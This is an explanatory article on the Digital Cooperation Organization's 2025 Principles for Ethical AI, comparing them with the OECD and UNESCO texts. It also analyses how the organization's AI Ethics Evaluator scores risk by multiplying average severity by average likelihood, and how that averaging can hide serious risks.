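# The Digital Cooperation Organization's Principles for Ethical AI and its AI Ethics Evaluator

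## What is the Digital Cooperation Organization, and why did it write principles for AI?

The Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO) is an intergovernmental body for the digital economy. It is based in Riyadh and has 16 member states, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and South Asia. Saudi Arabia, Bahrain, Jordan, Kuwait and Pakistan launched it in November 2020, and most of its work since then has concerned cross-border digital business, such as model startup laws, data transfers, digital trade, skills and foreign investment. Its work on AI ethics is fairly recent. In February 2025 the member states adopted the seven DCO Principles for Ethical AI (the Principles). In July 2025 the organization launched the DCO AI Ethics Evaluator (the Evaluator), an online questionnaire that people who build an AI system, or use one professionally, fill in to rate its ethical and human rights risks.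 Neither the Principles nor the Evaluator is legally binding.

Most of the documentation on the principles and the evaluator comes from the DCO, which has an interest in presenting them favorably. UN records and press reports cover the organization's history better than its work on AI.

### How the organization works

Ministers or their representatives sit on the DCO's Council. The Council meets yearly as the General Assembly, where it issues a declaration and approves the organization's projects. Its presidency rotates. Bahrain held it in 2023, Jordan in 2024, Kuwait in 2025 and Pakistan in 2026. The DCO also has an Executive Committee of seven states, and a General Secretariat under a secretary-general runs the programs.

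Companies, universities and international organizations can join as observers, a role the DCO describes as consultative and without a vote. The DCO had 44 observers in early 2025 and 62 a year later. They have included Deloitte, KPMG, Nvidia, Oracle, Visa and University College London, so some firms with a commercial stake in AI have a regular way to advise a body that writes guidance on AI ethics. According to the UN Office for South-South Cooperation's *Digital Cooperation Organization* entry, partners and observers also help fund specific initiatives.

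The DCO is an observer at the United Nations. Nine of its members requested this status in June 2022, according to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)* page, and the UN General Assembly granted it without a vote on 7 December 2022 in resolution 77/115 (recorded in the United Nations' *A/77/PV.47* (2022)). The status lets the DCO take part in the Assembly's sessions and work, but it does not mean the UN approves anything the DCO publishes. AI played no part in the case for observer status. In the United Nations' *Summary record of the 14th meeting* (2023), the Omani delegate mentions "apolitical technical support to States", the Pakistani delegate mentions internet governance, data protection and cybersecurity, and no speaker on the item mentions AI.

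### Members, candidates and the "Global South"

Nigeria and Oman joined the five founding members in April 2021, and Cyprus, Djibouti, Morocco and Rwanda had joined by September 2022. The Gambia and Ghana joined in February 2023, as reported in the Oman Observer's *Two new member states join DCO*. Bangladesh and Qatar followed in September 2023 and Greece in January 2024, bringing the total to 16. The same 16 states appear in the DCO's *Kuwait Declaration* (2026), which the Council adopted in February 2026.

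That number may soon rise. On 28 August 2026 the Council's approval of eight candidates became public: Albania, Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Lebanon, Palestine, Syria and Zambia. The DCO's *Eight Countries to Join the Digital Cooperation Organization in Landmark Expansion* (2026) explains that each becomes a member only once it has completed its national procedures and deposited an instrument of accession, the document by which a state formally joins a treaty. Until one of them does, the DCO has 16 members. Announcements tend to obscure this requirement. Azerbaijan's ministry, for example, titled its notice *Azerbaijan Admitted to the DCO*. Palestine has signed the organization's Charter, and the DCO's *State of Palestine signs Digital Cooperation Organization Charter* (2026) calls it a "Signatory Member". Tajikistan is to be an associate member, a lesser status that the Council created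 in 2025. Turkmenistan is at an earlier stage. The Government of Turkmenistan (2026) reported an online meeting with the DCO on 10 November about, among other things, a joint working group.

The DCO's members differ too much in wealth for "Global South" to be a good economic description of them. They include rich Gulf monarchies, low-income African states such as Rwanda and The Gambia, and two members of the European Union, Cyprus and Greece. On the UN's Frontier Technology Readiness Index, which rates a country's capacity to adopt new technology from 0 to 1, Cyprus scored 0.75 in the 2021 data and Saudi Arabia 0.65, while the lowest-ranked DCO member scored 0.09. If the term means countries outside the old industrialized West, it covers 14 of the 16 members, and the DCO's ministers use similar language in the Kuwait Declaration, where they commit themselves to "South-South and triangular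 cooperation".

Ministers used a better, if flattering, description of the membership in the DCO's February 2025 declaration: "a bridge between developed and emerging digital economies". Cyprus is an example of how the bridge is meant to work. Secretary-general Deemah AlYahya told the Cyprus Mail (2026) that the DCO regards the island as the "business and investment gateway" to the EU for Gulf countries and their neighbors.

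### Saudi Arabia's part

Saudi Arabia is one of sixteen DCO members, but it has a larger role than that suggests. It hosts the headquarters, and AlYahya, who is Saudi, has been secretary-general since 2021, with a new term that runs to 2029. The Saudi delegate introduced the resolution on observer status at the UN. When the Saudi presidency ended in 2023, the other members thanked the kingdom for its "visionary approach to establishing the Organization", in a statement carried by MyJoyOnline's *Digital Cooperation Organisation holds first in person General Assembly*.

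Saudi Arabia will preside over the Council again in 2027, but the presidency rotates, so this is weak evidence that it dominates the organization. Its role on the Executive Committee is stronger evidence, because it chaired the committee in both 2025 and 2026 while three of the other six seats changed hands. Saudi Arabia may plausibly contribute the most money as the host state, but the 2025 and 2026 declarations contain no budget or schedule of contributions to confirm this. These positions give Saudi Arabia influence over the agenda, but they are not evidence that Saudi officials drafted the Principles.

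### From the Riyadh Declaration to an ethics initiative

The DCO's first common statement on AI did come out of a Saudi event. On 13 September 2022, at the second Global AI Summit, the eleven states that then belonged to the DCO adopted the Riyadh AI Call for Action Declaration (the Riyadh Declaration), as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Digital Cooperation Organization Adopts Riyadh AI Declaration* reported. The Saudi Data and AI Authority, a government agency, issued the press release, PR Newswire's *Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO) announces Riyadh AI Declaration* (2022). It lists seven pillars:

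1. closing the digital divide
2. empowering underprivileged communities
3. promoting digital development
4. ensuring fairness and non-discrimination
5. driving innovation in AI
6. using AI against climate change
7. international collaboration and cooperation

Most of these pillars are aims of a development program, which assumes that the members need more AI. Only the fourth limits how an AI system may treat people. No pillar is devoted to privacy, accountability, transparency or human oversight, which are all among the Principles of 2025. The two lists are easy to confuse because both have seven entries, but the only heading they share is fairness and non-discrimination.

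The two texts are linked by the action areas that accompany the pillars, in which the members pledged, among other things, to "adopt comprehensive AI ethical guidelines". In December 2022 the Council also approved a general roadmap to 2030, and the DCO cites both documents as the basis for the Ethical AI Governance initiative it began in 2024.

Two of the initiative's six stated objectives largely explain why a body for the digital economy would write principles for AI. One is to reduce fragmentation, so that AI rules in the member states are compatible. A company that sells an AI service in Jordan, Nigeria and Pakistan has lower costs if the three governments have roughly the same requirements. This is the DCO's usual work, and it had been making the same argument about data transfers and startup law. The Principles take up one paragraph of a 52-paragraph declaration in which the ministers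 also adopted a Model Startup Act and a set of data privacy principles. The other objective, which the DCO puts first, is to place itself "at the forefront of ethical AI development and governance advocacy". A young organization has obvious reasons to want that standing. The two objectives are compatible, but only the first gives a member government much reason to act on the Principles.

### Sixteen different starting points

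As groundwork the DCO studied what its members already had. The result is the DCO's *Responsible AI Governance* (2025), whose file on the organization's website goes by the name *AI Global Practices Report* (2025). It was the first output of the project that led to the Evaluator. The DCO calls AI governance among its members "fragmented" and sorts them by the state of their national AI strategy. Arranged by region, its findings look like this:

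| Region | Clear roadmap for AI | Policy or strategy in preparation | No formal strategy yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf | Bahrain, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia | | Kuwait |
| Jordan and Morocco | Jordan | Morocco | |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda | | Djibouti, The Gambia |
| South Asia | | Bangladesh, Pakistan | |
| European Union | Cyprus | Greece | |

Wealthier members do not always have an AI strategy. Kuwait scores 0.64 on the readiness index and had no strategy, whereas Rwanda and Nigeria had one despite far lower scores. In the DCO's judgment, a country can also make progress on ethics before its strategy is finished. The report places Morocco, which was still preparing its policy, with Nigeria and Saudi Arabia as the members furthest along in bringing ethics and human rights into AI policy. The DCO is not a disinterested judge, because it is grading its own members, including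 its host country. The interviews for the report date from autumn 2024, and some governments' policies will have changed since.

Those interviews deserve less weight than the survey of strategies. The DCO asked 39 people at its roundtables in Riyadh and Singapore how various groups in their country perceive AI, on a scale from 1 to 5. Thirty gave government a 4 or 5, and thirty did the same for the private sector. The most common answer for civil society was 3, from 15 people. The DCO infers that the public does not yet fully trust AI and that governance has to address this. But the respondents had come to an event on ethical AI, and they were guessing at other people's opinions. The DCO itself says the sample is small and not scientific.

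The recommendations are more concrete. Member states should agree on what counts as AI, because several national definitions are too narrow or vague to build rules on. They should also write a common strategy, set up national bodies to oversee AI, and decide how to enforce their rules.

### Why a text without legal force

The Principles are non-binding, meaning that states use them to declare a commitment or give advice without creating a legal duty. A government that ignores them breaks no law and faces no penalty, and a citizen harmed by an AI system cannot sue on the basis of them. In the February 2025 declaration, the ministers adopt the Principles "as a reference to guide comprehensive frameworks", but set no deadline for putting them into practice and create no duty to report.

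A treaty, by contrast, binds the states that join it. The DCO's own Charter works this way, which is why the eight candidates now have to complete an accession procedure. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, opened for signature a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The DCO discusses this treaty in its report.

Non-binding principles had practical advantages for the DCO. The DCO says it wanted consistent standards with "flexibility for localized implementation", and the table above suggests why. A treaty would have had to suit three states without an AI strategy as well as Cyprus and Greece, which are already subject to the EU's AI Act, a binding regulation in force since August 2024. It would also have had to go through 16 national ratification procedures. In its review of ways to govern AI, the World Bank also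 considers adaptability the strength of soft law, its term for non-binding agreements, national AI principles and technical standards.

The DCO's report also distinguishes a "soft" approach to AI governance, as in Singapore and the United States, from a "prescriptive" one, as in the EU and China. The DCO found that the two complement each other, since countries with strict rules tend to build them on principles first worked out in voluntary texts. On this view, the Principles are a first stage that national law can follow, and the DCO's guidebook for policymakers (2026) is meant to help governments take that step. This is a fair account of how some AI law came about, but the step depends entirely on the governments, because the DCO can only recommend supervisory authorities and enforcement, as its report does.

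After the General Assembly of February 2026, the Cyprus Mail quoted Secretary-General AlYahya on "initiating negotiations toward an AI Treaty". The Kuwait Declaration, adopted at that assembly, does not mention such a treaty.

### Adoption, launch and a common error about dates

The ministers adopted the Principles on 19 February 2025 at the fourth General Assembly, held on the Jordanian shore of the Dead Sea. They also endorsed the Evaluator, which was not yet open to users. Omar Saud Al-Omar, the Kuwaiti minister who then chaired the Council, announced the Evaluator's launch on 10 July 2025 in Geneva, during two UN-linked meetings, the AI for Good Summit and the WSIS+20 forum on the information society.

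The declaration that adopts the Principles and endorses the Evaluator is dated 19 February 2025, and the DCO wrote in its launch announcement of July 2025 that the member states had endorsed the Principles "earlier this year". Some accounts date both instruments to 2024, the year the DCO began the initiative and carried out the interviews. The DCO's own library may have added to the confusion, since its *Annual reports and declarations* dates the Riyadh Declaration of 2022 to June 2024.

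## What do the seven principles say, and how do they differ from the OECD and UNESCO texts?

The seven principles are accountability, transparency and explainability, fairness and non-discrimination, privacy, sustainability and environmental impact, human-centered development and social benefit, and human autonomy and oversight. Under each principle, the DCO gives a short definition followed by up to two pages of requirements. The titles are conventional, and most of the differences from other texts are in the requirements.

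The two main texts for comparison are older than the DCO's principles. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI principles in 2019 and revised them in May 2024. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021.

### Who has to do what

Almost all the requirements apply to "AI Entities", the DCO's term for the organizations and individuals, in government or business, that develop or deploy an AI system. A ministry that uses a model to screen benefit claims is an AI Entity, and so is the company that sold it the model. Regulators' only separate task is to help balance transparency against trade secrets and other commercial interests.

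The DCO mostly leaves advice for governments to its other publications, which is strange because governments adopted the principles as a guide to their own policy. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) has five principles for everyone involved with AI, followed by five recommendations for governments on matters such as research funding and retraining. UNESCO's text also has "Policy Action Areas" for policymakers, according to UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*.

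The Principles use the word "must" more than thirty times, yet the DCO introduces them as "not intended to be restrictive" and as a "constructive roadmap". Taken literally, these conflict, since a rule that a company must obtain consent restricts the company. The OECD avoided this conflict by writing "should". The DCO most likely uses "must" to describe ethical conduct and leaves each government to decide whether to make that conduct a legal requirement. Its June 2026 guidebook supports this reading, because it offers governments "soft, medium, and hard policy levers" and a template for a national AI law.

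### The human rights reasoning

The DCO's *Rights by Design* (2025), a companion report on AI and human rights, explains the reasoning behind the list. It argues that human rights belong to everyone, so they give governments with different legal systems a common minimum. A state that writes them into its first AI policy has a stable basis for more detailed rules later and encourages companies to respect those rights in the meantime.

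The DCO is less clear about which account of human rights it means. It cites the Universal Declaration of 1948 and the two UN covenants of 1966, but also the Cairo Declaration of Human Rights in Islam, which it calls an "alternative framework based on Shari'a law". It does not discuss where these texts conflict.

*Rights by Design* covers eight rights: privacy, non-discrimination, freedom of opinion and expression, work, education, health, a healthy environment, and participation in cultural life. People the DCO interviewed at its roundtables considered the first three most relevant to AI. Privacy, non-discrimination, and the environment each became a principle, while work and culture became parts of broader principles. The Principles do not mention freedom of expression.

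### Accountability

AI Entities must identify the individuals, teams or organizations responsible for a system at every stage, from its design to its performance in use. If a hospital's diagnostic system starts making errors a year after installation, someone at the hospital or the supplier should already have the job of noticing and fixing them.

The DCO also puts reliability under this principle. AI Entities must test systems continuously, monitor them for vulnerabilities, and estimate the likelihood and impact of each risk. They must also build in redundancy so that a system keeps working correctly when part of it fails.

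The Principles offer much less to a person harmed by a system. People should be able to understand and challenge a decision, but the DCO names no body to hear complaints and does not mention compensation. The DCO's *Rights by Design* recommends grievance procedures, penalties, free hotlines for reporting violations, and mandatory human rights impact assessments in critical sectors. These stronger proposals are not in the text the ministers adopted.

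### Transparency and explainability

The DCO uses "transparency" to mean disclosing when an AI system is in use and what data it processes, and "explainability" to mean explaining how the system reaches its decisions. AI Entities must tell users that they are dealing with an AI system. They should also communicate the system's purpose and limitations and, "where appropriate", offer a human alternative. Explanations must be simple enough for the person affected to understand the outcome and, if necessary, contest it.

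Many AI systems are "black boxes" whose internal workings people cannot easily interpret. For these, the DCO accepts outcome-based explanations and thorough documentation of quality checks instead. It does not define outcome-based explanations. Presumably, a bank could tell a rejected loan applicant which facts counted against the application without describing the model's internal calculation. This is practical, but an explanation that fits the outcome may not match how the model reached it.

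This principle also covers misinformation. AI Entities must take measures to ensure the "transparency and veracity" of the information their systems generate or spread.

### Fairness and non-discrimination

AI Entities must check their training data, algorithms and outputs for bias, audit their systems regularly, and change them when they find a problem. The DCO distinguishes direct discrimination, in which a system explicitly treats groups differently, from indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule disadvantages one group.

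The DCO's *Rights by Design* gives the example of a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, introduced in 2013, that used nationality and ethnicity as risk factors. The tax authorities falsely accused thousands of families, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. An audit of the system's inputs could have found that problem. Indirect discrimination is harder to find, because a postal code can stand in for ethnicity without anyone intending it.

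The Principles give gender, nationality, race, age, disability, ethnic origin and cultural background as examples of protected characteristics. They don't mention religion, which is surprising, especially since the DCO includes it in its definition of human rights in *Rights by Design*. The words "such as" leave the list open, so the omission does not permit religious discrimination.

The DCO Principles give culture more attention than most such texts do. The DCO wants AI systems to enhance cultural diversity and their outcomes to respect "local values". The DCO's *Rights by Design* explains this by citing, among other problems, recommendation systems that narrow what people see and digital collections that misrepresent minorities. But local values can conflict with equal treatment, and the Principles have no rule for deciding which comes first. The conflict could arise in practice, since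 Jordan's AI ethics charter refers to religious values and social customs, and Qatar's AI strategy refers to religious and cultural norms.

### Privacy

The privacy principle has the most technical rules, many of them familiar from data protection law. The DCO requires explicit, informed and freely given consent before an AI Entity collects, uses or discloses "certain personal data", particularly data about health, personal beliefs or political affiliations. AI Entities may collect only the data a system strictly needs, and must reassess the processing if its purpose changes. People should be able to opt out of datasets "to the greatest extent possible".

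The DCO also recommends differential privacy, which adds statistical noise to results so that they reveal little about any one person, and zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. Its guidance on data breaches is weaker. It says that notifying the authorities or the people affected after a significant breach "may help mitigate potential harm", but does not require it.

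The principle covers people's movements, decisions, mental states and relationships as well as their data. *Rights by Design* gives examples such as facial recognition that tracks where people go, algorithms that affect who gets a loan or a job, and software that infers emotions from emails. It also found that 12 of the 16 DCO members had a data protection law and nine had a dedicated data protection authority. The consent rules would therefore bring the most change in the other four members, Bangladesh, Djibouti, The Gambia and Pakistan.

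### Sustainability and environmental impact

The DCO asks AI Entities to choose low-power hardware, write efficient algorithms, move data centers to renewable energy and use better cooling. It also asks them to measure and report energy use and carbon emissions, and to set targets that tighten over time. The principle also covers using AI for climate action, such as modeling the climate and managing power grids.

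The DCO's *Rights by Design* cites Google's own figures, according to which the company's greenhouse gas emissions were almost 50% higher in 2023 than in 2019, largely because of data centers. But the Principles contain no numerical limits, and only companies that run data centers can carry out many of the measures. A clinic that rents access to a model, for example, can choose its supplier but not how the data center is cooled.

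### Human-centered development, autonomy and oversight

The sixth principle covers AI's effects on people's lives and work. AI Entities should assess how a system affects individuals and communities, including psychological effects such as dependence on AI services. They must also assess its impact on the workforce and set up retraining. The DCO wants AI to complement workers rather than displace them. It gives these duties to the developer or deployer, whereas the OECD asks governments to ensure a fair transition for workers, including through social protection. The DCO's approach holds whoever causes the change responsible, but a company has little reason to retrain its customers' employees.

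Human oversight became a separate principle late in the drafting. Digital Watch's *Day 0 Event #173 Building Ethical AI* (2024) records that in December 2024 the DCO and the consultancy Access Partnership presented a draft with six principles, one of which combined accountability with oversight. The version adopted two months later had seven.

Under the seventh principle, humans "shall always be able to control and supersede AI decisions", and they must keep the power to correct, suspend or shut down a faulty system. A person need not approve every output. The DCO also accepts supervisory control, in which people monitor a system and step in when necessary, and it wants clear thresholds for doing so. Designers should counter automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The DCO asks for special care in healthcare, courts and military applications, though it does not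 rule out any kind of weapon. The OECD principles do not mention military applications.

### Comparison with the OECD and UNESCO

The UNESCO column below is based on a summary of UNESCO's values and principles by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a Canadian nonprofit, and on Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*, which quotes some of the main clauses.

| Subject | DCO Principles (2025) | OECD AI Principles (2024 version) | UNESCO Recommendation (2021) |
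|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and robustness | Reliability, under accountability | Separate principle | Separate principle |
| Democracy and rule of law | Only in annexes about other texts | In the title of a principle | "Peaceful and just societies" |
| Social scoring and mass surveillance | No clause | No clause | AI should not serve either purpose |
| Environment | Separate principle with practical measures | Part of the first principle | Compliance with environmental law |
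| Culture | Cultural life and local values, under fairness | Diversity, in a list of values | Diversity, consistent with human rights law |
| Human control | Power to correct, suspend or shut down | Power to override, repair or decommission | Final responsibility lies with a human |

The DCO puts reliability under accountability, which leaves a gap on safety. It asks for "consistent and predictable performance", while the OECD wants systems to avoid unreasonable safety risks even under "foreseeable use or misuse". A voice-cloning tool that performs consistently for a fraudster could meet the DCO's requirement and still fail the OECD's. The DCO covers some parts of safety elsewhere, such as cybersecurity under privacy.

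Under human-centered development, the DCO also requires mechanisms to "override, repair, or decommission" harmful systems. The OECD had added almost the same three verbs to its own principles in May 2024, so the DCO's drafters probably worked from the OECD text. The OECD's mechanisms apply when a system risks causing undue harm, while the DCO's apply when a system causes harm.

The Principles mention democracy and the rule of law only in annexes that describe other organizations' texts. The DCO gives no reason for this. One may be that its members include several monarchies whose elected bodies have limited power. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Saudi Arabia also belongs to the G20, whose leaders, according to the OECD, welcomed AI principles in 2019 that were drawn from the OECD's own. The omission matters most when the state uses AI. The DCO wants human judgment to remain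 central in court decisions, but it does not ask whether the court or the police had legal authority to use the system.

UNESCO's text says AI "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Social scoring means rating people on their behavior or personal characteristics. In the South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm*, UNESCO spokeswoman Gabriela Ramos called such technologies invasive and contrary to human rights. The DCO's principles contain no equivalent statement. They call for transparency in surveillance systems and safeguards against "unwarranted intrusion", which implies that some AI surveillance is acceptable.

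The DCO knew about the issue, because its *Rights by Design* names mass surveillance as a threat to privacy and lists social scoring among the practices that the EU prohibits. The omission probably has little practical effect, because UNESCO's clause is voluntary, and Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) noted that some of the states accepting it were known for such surveillance.

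The difference in wording on **misinformation** is arguably the most troubling. The OECD wants mechanisms to strengthen the integrity of information "where technically feasible" and "while ensuring respect for freedom of expression". The DCO demands veracity without either qualification. No developer can guarantee that everything a language model writes is true, and a government that copied this demand into law would have a new ground for punishing speech. The DCO notes in *Rights by Design* that some internet safety laws have created "new tools for censorship".

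### Highly capable general-purpose AI

The Principles have no specific rules for general-purpose AI (models that can perform many tasks) or for its most capable forms. The general rules still apply, so the developer of a powerful model must test it continuously and keep the ability to shut it down. But the DCO does not set a capability level at which extra duties begin, or ask developers to test for dangerous abilities before release.

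The OECD principles do not do this either, although *Evolving with innovation*, an article on the OECD's policy website, links the 2024 update to advances in general-purpose and generative AI. The gap is also less serious for the DCO, whose members probably use far more of these models than they develop.

In an annex, the DCO quotes an OECD definition that was already out of date, under which AI systems make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions". The OECD had replaced it in November 2023, adding "content" to the outputs to make clear that the definition covers generative AI. The DCO advises its members to agree on a definition but does not choose one itself.

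### Is the overlap useful?

Resembling other texts has practical advantages. The OECD's *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence* presents its principles as a foundation for "international cooperation and interoperability". A company that has organized its checks around the OECD principles can reuse most of those checks in a DCO country. Ghana's AI strategy already follows the OECD and UNESCO principles, according to *Rights by Design*, so Ghana can use the DCO's list without starting again. Seven entirely new principles would have added to the fragmentation that the DCO wants to reduce.

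However, the DCO's members had already accepted much of this content, since all 16 belong to UNESCO. Many other sets of principles also existed. Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023) reviewed 200 sets of guidelines and recommendations in *Worldwide AI ethics*. *Politics by Automatic Means*, a critique of AI ethics in the workplace, cites an earlier review of 84 standards in which only five themes appeared in most of them: transparency, fairness, responsibility, privacy and the avoidance of harm. The DCO's first four titles match all of these except the avoidance of harm, which has no title of its own.

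The criticism is fair for the principles' titles but less fair for their requirements. The DCO text is more specific than the OECD's about energy use, consent and companies' duties toward workers, and a government could turn some of those passages into procurement conditions with little rewriting. The government would still need the OECD and UNESCO texts for the rule of law, freedom of expression and limits on surveillance.

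## How does the AI Ethics Evaluator turn answers into a risk rating?

The Evaluator asks the user about the severity and likelihood of various harms from one AI system. It uses the answers to calculate a score in each of six risk categories, then rates each category low, medium or high. The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. It sometimes gives a very serious risk a medium or even a low rating.

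### How the DCO and Access Partnership built it

The DCO developed the tool with the consultancy Access Partnership. Access Partnership's *Enabling AI governance from principles to practice* describes the work without naming the client, but the 16 member states and the name of the tool indicate that it was almost certainly the DCO. The client commissioned the firm to define its ethical principles and build the Evaluator. The firm also carried out two background studies and wrote a guidebook for governments. Having the same firm work on both the principles and the Evaluator helps consistency, but it means that nobody independent checked how well the two match.

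In December 2024 the DCO tried out the framework, with the tool still a prototype, on an audience at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), the UN's yearly meeting on internet policy. According to Digital Watch's transcript, Matthew Sharp of Access Partnership argued that many existing tools fit only the country that wrote them, verify actions instead of assessing risks, or leave out deployers. He also called the DCO's tool the one "most focused on human rights", but as a co-developer he is not an impartial judge.

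Three groups then had 15 minutes to score the risks of an imaginary system. The captions in the IGF's *Event 173 Building Ethical AI* (2024) record some of their results:

- **Content moderation on a social media platform.** The group gave transparency a medium severity and a high likelihood, for a score of 6. It was more worried about posts being taken down without a human check, which it rated high on both.
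- **Medical diagnosis.** The group gave explainability a 6, discrimination a 4 and privacy a 9, because a leak of health data could lead to many other problems.
- **Screening job applicants.** The group expected a system trained on past hiring to favor white men. It gave discrimination a 3 for likelihood and a 3 for severity, and called this "quite high".

Judging by these numbers, the exercise probably used a three-point scale, on which 9 is the worst possible score, whereas the released tool uses a five-point scale, on which 9 is a medium risk. The exercise therefore tested the idea of multiplying severity by likelihood, but not the scale or thresholds that users now get. Each group also had a different system, so the results cannot show whether two people would give the same system similar scores.

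Most of the design was already in place by then, including the six categories, the averages and the chart of results. The DCO credits "extensive stakeholder consultations" for the final version but does not list the changes that resulted.

The DCO's user guide to the tool, *Responsible and Ethical AI* (2025), lists the sources that inspired the questions and recommendations. They include UNESCO's Recommendation, the OECD AI Principles, the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines and AI Act, *Ethically Aligned Design* from the engineering association IEEE, and the AI risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency. The guide does not trace any particular question or threshold to a specific source.

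### From registration to report

A user registers and chooses a role, either developer or deployer. For example, a company that trained a diagnostic model is a developer, and a hospital that buys the system is a deployer. Developers answer questions about design and technical choices, while deployers answer questions about daily operation and effects on people.

The user then enters a country and selects the type of technology, the type of data, the field of use and the scale of impact from four menus. The scale runs from "system-specific", for a system that affects only its direct users, to "society-level". The DCO collects this information "for statistical purposes", and none of it changes the questions or the score.

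Next comes the questionnaire itself. One sample question asks for the most sensitive type of decision the system makes. The five possible answers run from basic data processing to decisions affecting fundamental rights, and presumably each corresponds to a severity from 1 to 5. Users can mark a question "Not Applicable". The questions fall into these categories:

| Risk category | Principle behind it | Example of a risk |
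|---|---|---|
| Accountability failures and oversight gaps | Accountability; human autonomy and oversight | Too little human checking of critical decisions |
| Transparency deficits and explanation inadequacies | Transparency and explainability | Users cannot understand or challenge an outcome |
| Discrimination risks and fairness concerns | Fairness and non-discrimination | The system performs worse for some groups |
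| Privacy vulnerabilities and data protection threats | Privacy | Unauthorized collection of sensitive data |
| Environmental impact risks and resource consumption | Sustainability and environmental impact | Excessive energy use |
| Human welfare risks and social harm potential | Human-centered development and social benefit | People lose skills they no longer practice |

The Evaluator covers the seven principles in six categories because it combines accountability and human oversight. The DCO says this keeps the questionnaire simple and that the two are measured in similar ways. But the December 2024 draft already treated them as a single principle, so the DCO more likely split that principle later and left the questionnaire unchanged.

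The DCO also links the categories to human rights, including freedom of opinion and expression, which the Principles omit. A user may therefore come across the subject, but it has no category or score of its own.

When the user has finished, the software draws a radar chart, a diagram with one axis for each category, on which a longer spike means a higher risk. It also gives an overall rating "for general guidance". The user can download a report with recommendations in six areas:

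1. system architecture and development
2. validation and testing
3. data management
4. operational controls
5. documentation and reporting
6. continuous evolution, meaning updates based on monitoring and feedback

A problem in one risk category can lead to recommendations in several of these areas. A privacy risk, for instance, may call for new access controls and an audit trail. The advice also depends on the user's role. On fairness, the Evaluator advises developers to build bias detection into the system, and deployers to switch it on, configure it and run regular checks. For a low rating, it recommends verifying and maintaining existing controls, and for a high rating, adding a comprehensive set of new ones.

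The DCO's live tool had seven steps by July 2026, but the screenshots in the user guide show six, so the questionnaire may have changed slightly since the DCO described it.

### The formula and its thresholds

For each category, the software averages the severity ratings, averages the likelihood ratings, and multiplies the two:

**risk score = average severity × average likelihood**

Severity runs from 1 (minimal impact) to 5 (critical impact), and likelihood from 1 (rare) to 5 (almost certain). The score therefore lies between 1 and 25. A score up to 2 is low, a score above 2 and up to 9 is medium, and anything above 9 is high. With whole numbers, the possible results are:

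| | Likelihood 1 | Likelihood 2 | Likelihood 3 | Likelihood 4 | Likelihood 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Severity 1** | 1 low | 2 low | 3 medium | 4 medium | 5 medium |
| **Severity 2** | 2 low | 4 medium | 6 medium | 8 medium | 10 high |
| **Severity 3** | 3 medium | 6 medium | 9 medium | 12 high | 15 high |
| **Severity 4** | 4 medium | 8 medium | 12 high | 16 high | 20 high |
| **Severity 5** | 5 medium | 10 high | 15 high | 20 high | 25 high |

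Of the 25 combinations, 3 are low, 12 are medium and 10 are high. In one of the DCO's two examples, a privacy risk with a severity of 4 and a likelihood of 3 scores 12, which is high and "requires immediate action". In the other, an oversight risk with a severity of 2 and a likelihood of 3 scores 6, which is medium. The DCO describes low risks as "exactly 1 or 2", which leaves out fractions such as 1.5 that averages often produce. The software presumably counts them as low.

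The thresholds are cautious for a single risk, since almost any concern gets at least a medium rating. But multiplying severity by likelihood makes the two interchangeable. A rare critical harm scores 5 (medium), while an almost certain minor harm scores 10 (high). A facial recognition system that very occasionally sends an innocent person to jail would therefore rank below a system that constantly causes small annoyances.

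The method is conventional. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes risk matrices, like the table above, as a visual aid for setting priorities, and notes that some AI developers include basic ones in their safety frameworks. The numbers can mislead if people treat them as measurements. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), which applies such scoring to AI tests, explains that assessors choose a likelihood score from evidence, judgment and experience rather than calculating a statistical probability. A likelihood score of 4 therefore does not mean twice the likelihood of a score of 2, and a system's risk score of 12 does not mean it is twice as risky as one that scores 6.

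Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. They add that discrimination and human rights harms are hard to estimate even on rough scales. They write about the most capable general-purpose models, but the point also applies to the Evaluator because it rates human rights harms.

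Clear definitions for each number would help. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 0% for the precision of its risk methodology, partly because it was unclear how the company arrived at the numbers it multiplied. The DCO does somewhat better because its sample question ties each answer to a recognizable kind of decision, but its user guide describes the five-point scales only with short labels such as "minor impact" and "high impact".

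The rating also determines how soon the user should repeat the assessment:

| Risk level | Full assessment | Rapid review | After a significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Every 6 months | Every 2 months | Immediately |
| Medium | Every 12 months | Every 4 months | Within 1 month |
| Low | Every 18 months | Every 6 months | Within 2 months |

The DCO sets these intervals for whole systems, although it rates each category separately. It does not specify which rating determines the interval when a system is low risk for privacy and high risk for fairness. The safest reading is that the highest rating applies.

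### How averaging can bury a serious risk

In a hypothetical category with four questions, a user rates one risk 5 for severity and 5 for likelihood, meaning a critical harm that is almost certain. The other three risks are trivial and get 1 for both. The average severity is (5 + 1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 2, and the average likelihood is also 2. The category scores 2 × 2 = 4, a medium risk, though the serious risk alone would score 25.

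Adding questions that carry only trivial risks lowers the score further. With one trivial risk beside the serious one, the category scores 9, which is medium. With nine, both averages fall to 1.4 and the score to 1.96, which is low. The DCO does not publish the number of questions in each category, so outsiders cannot tell how much trivial risks lower scores in practice.

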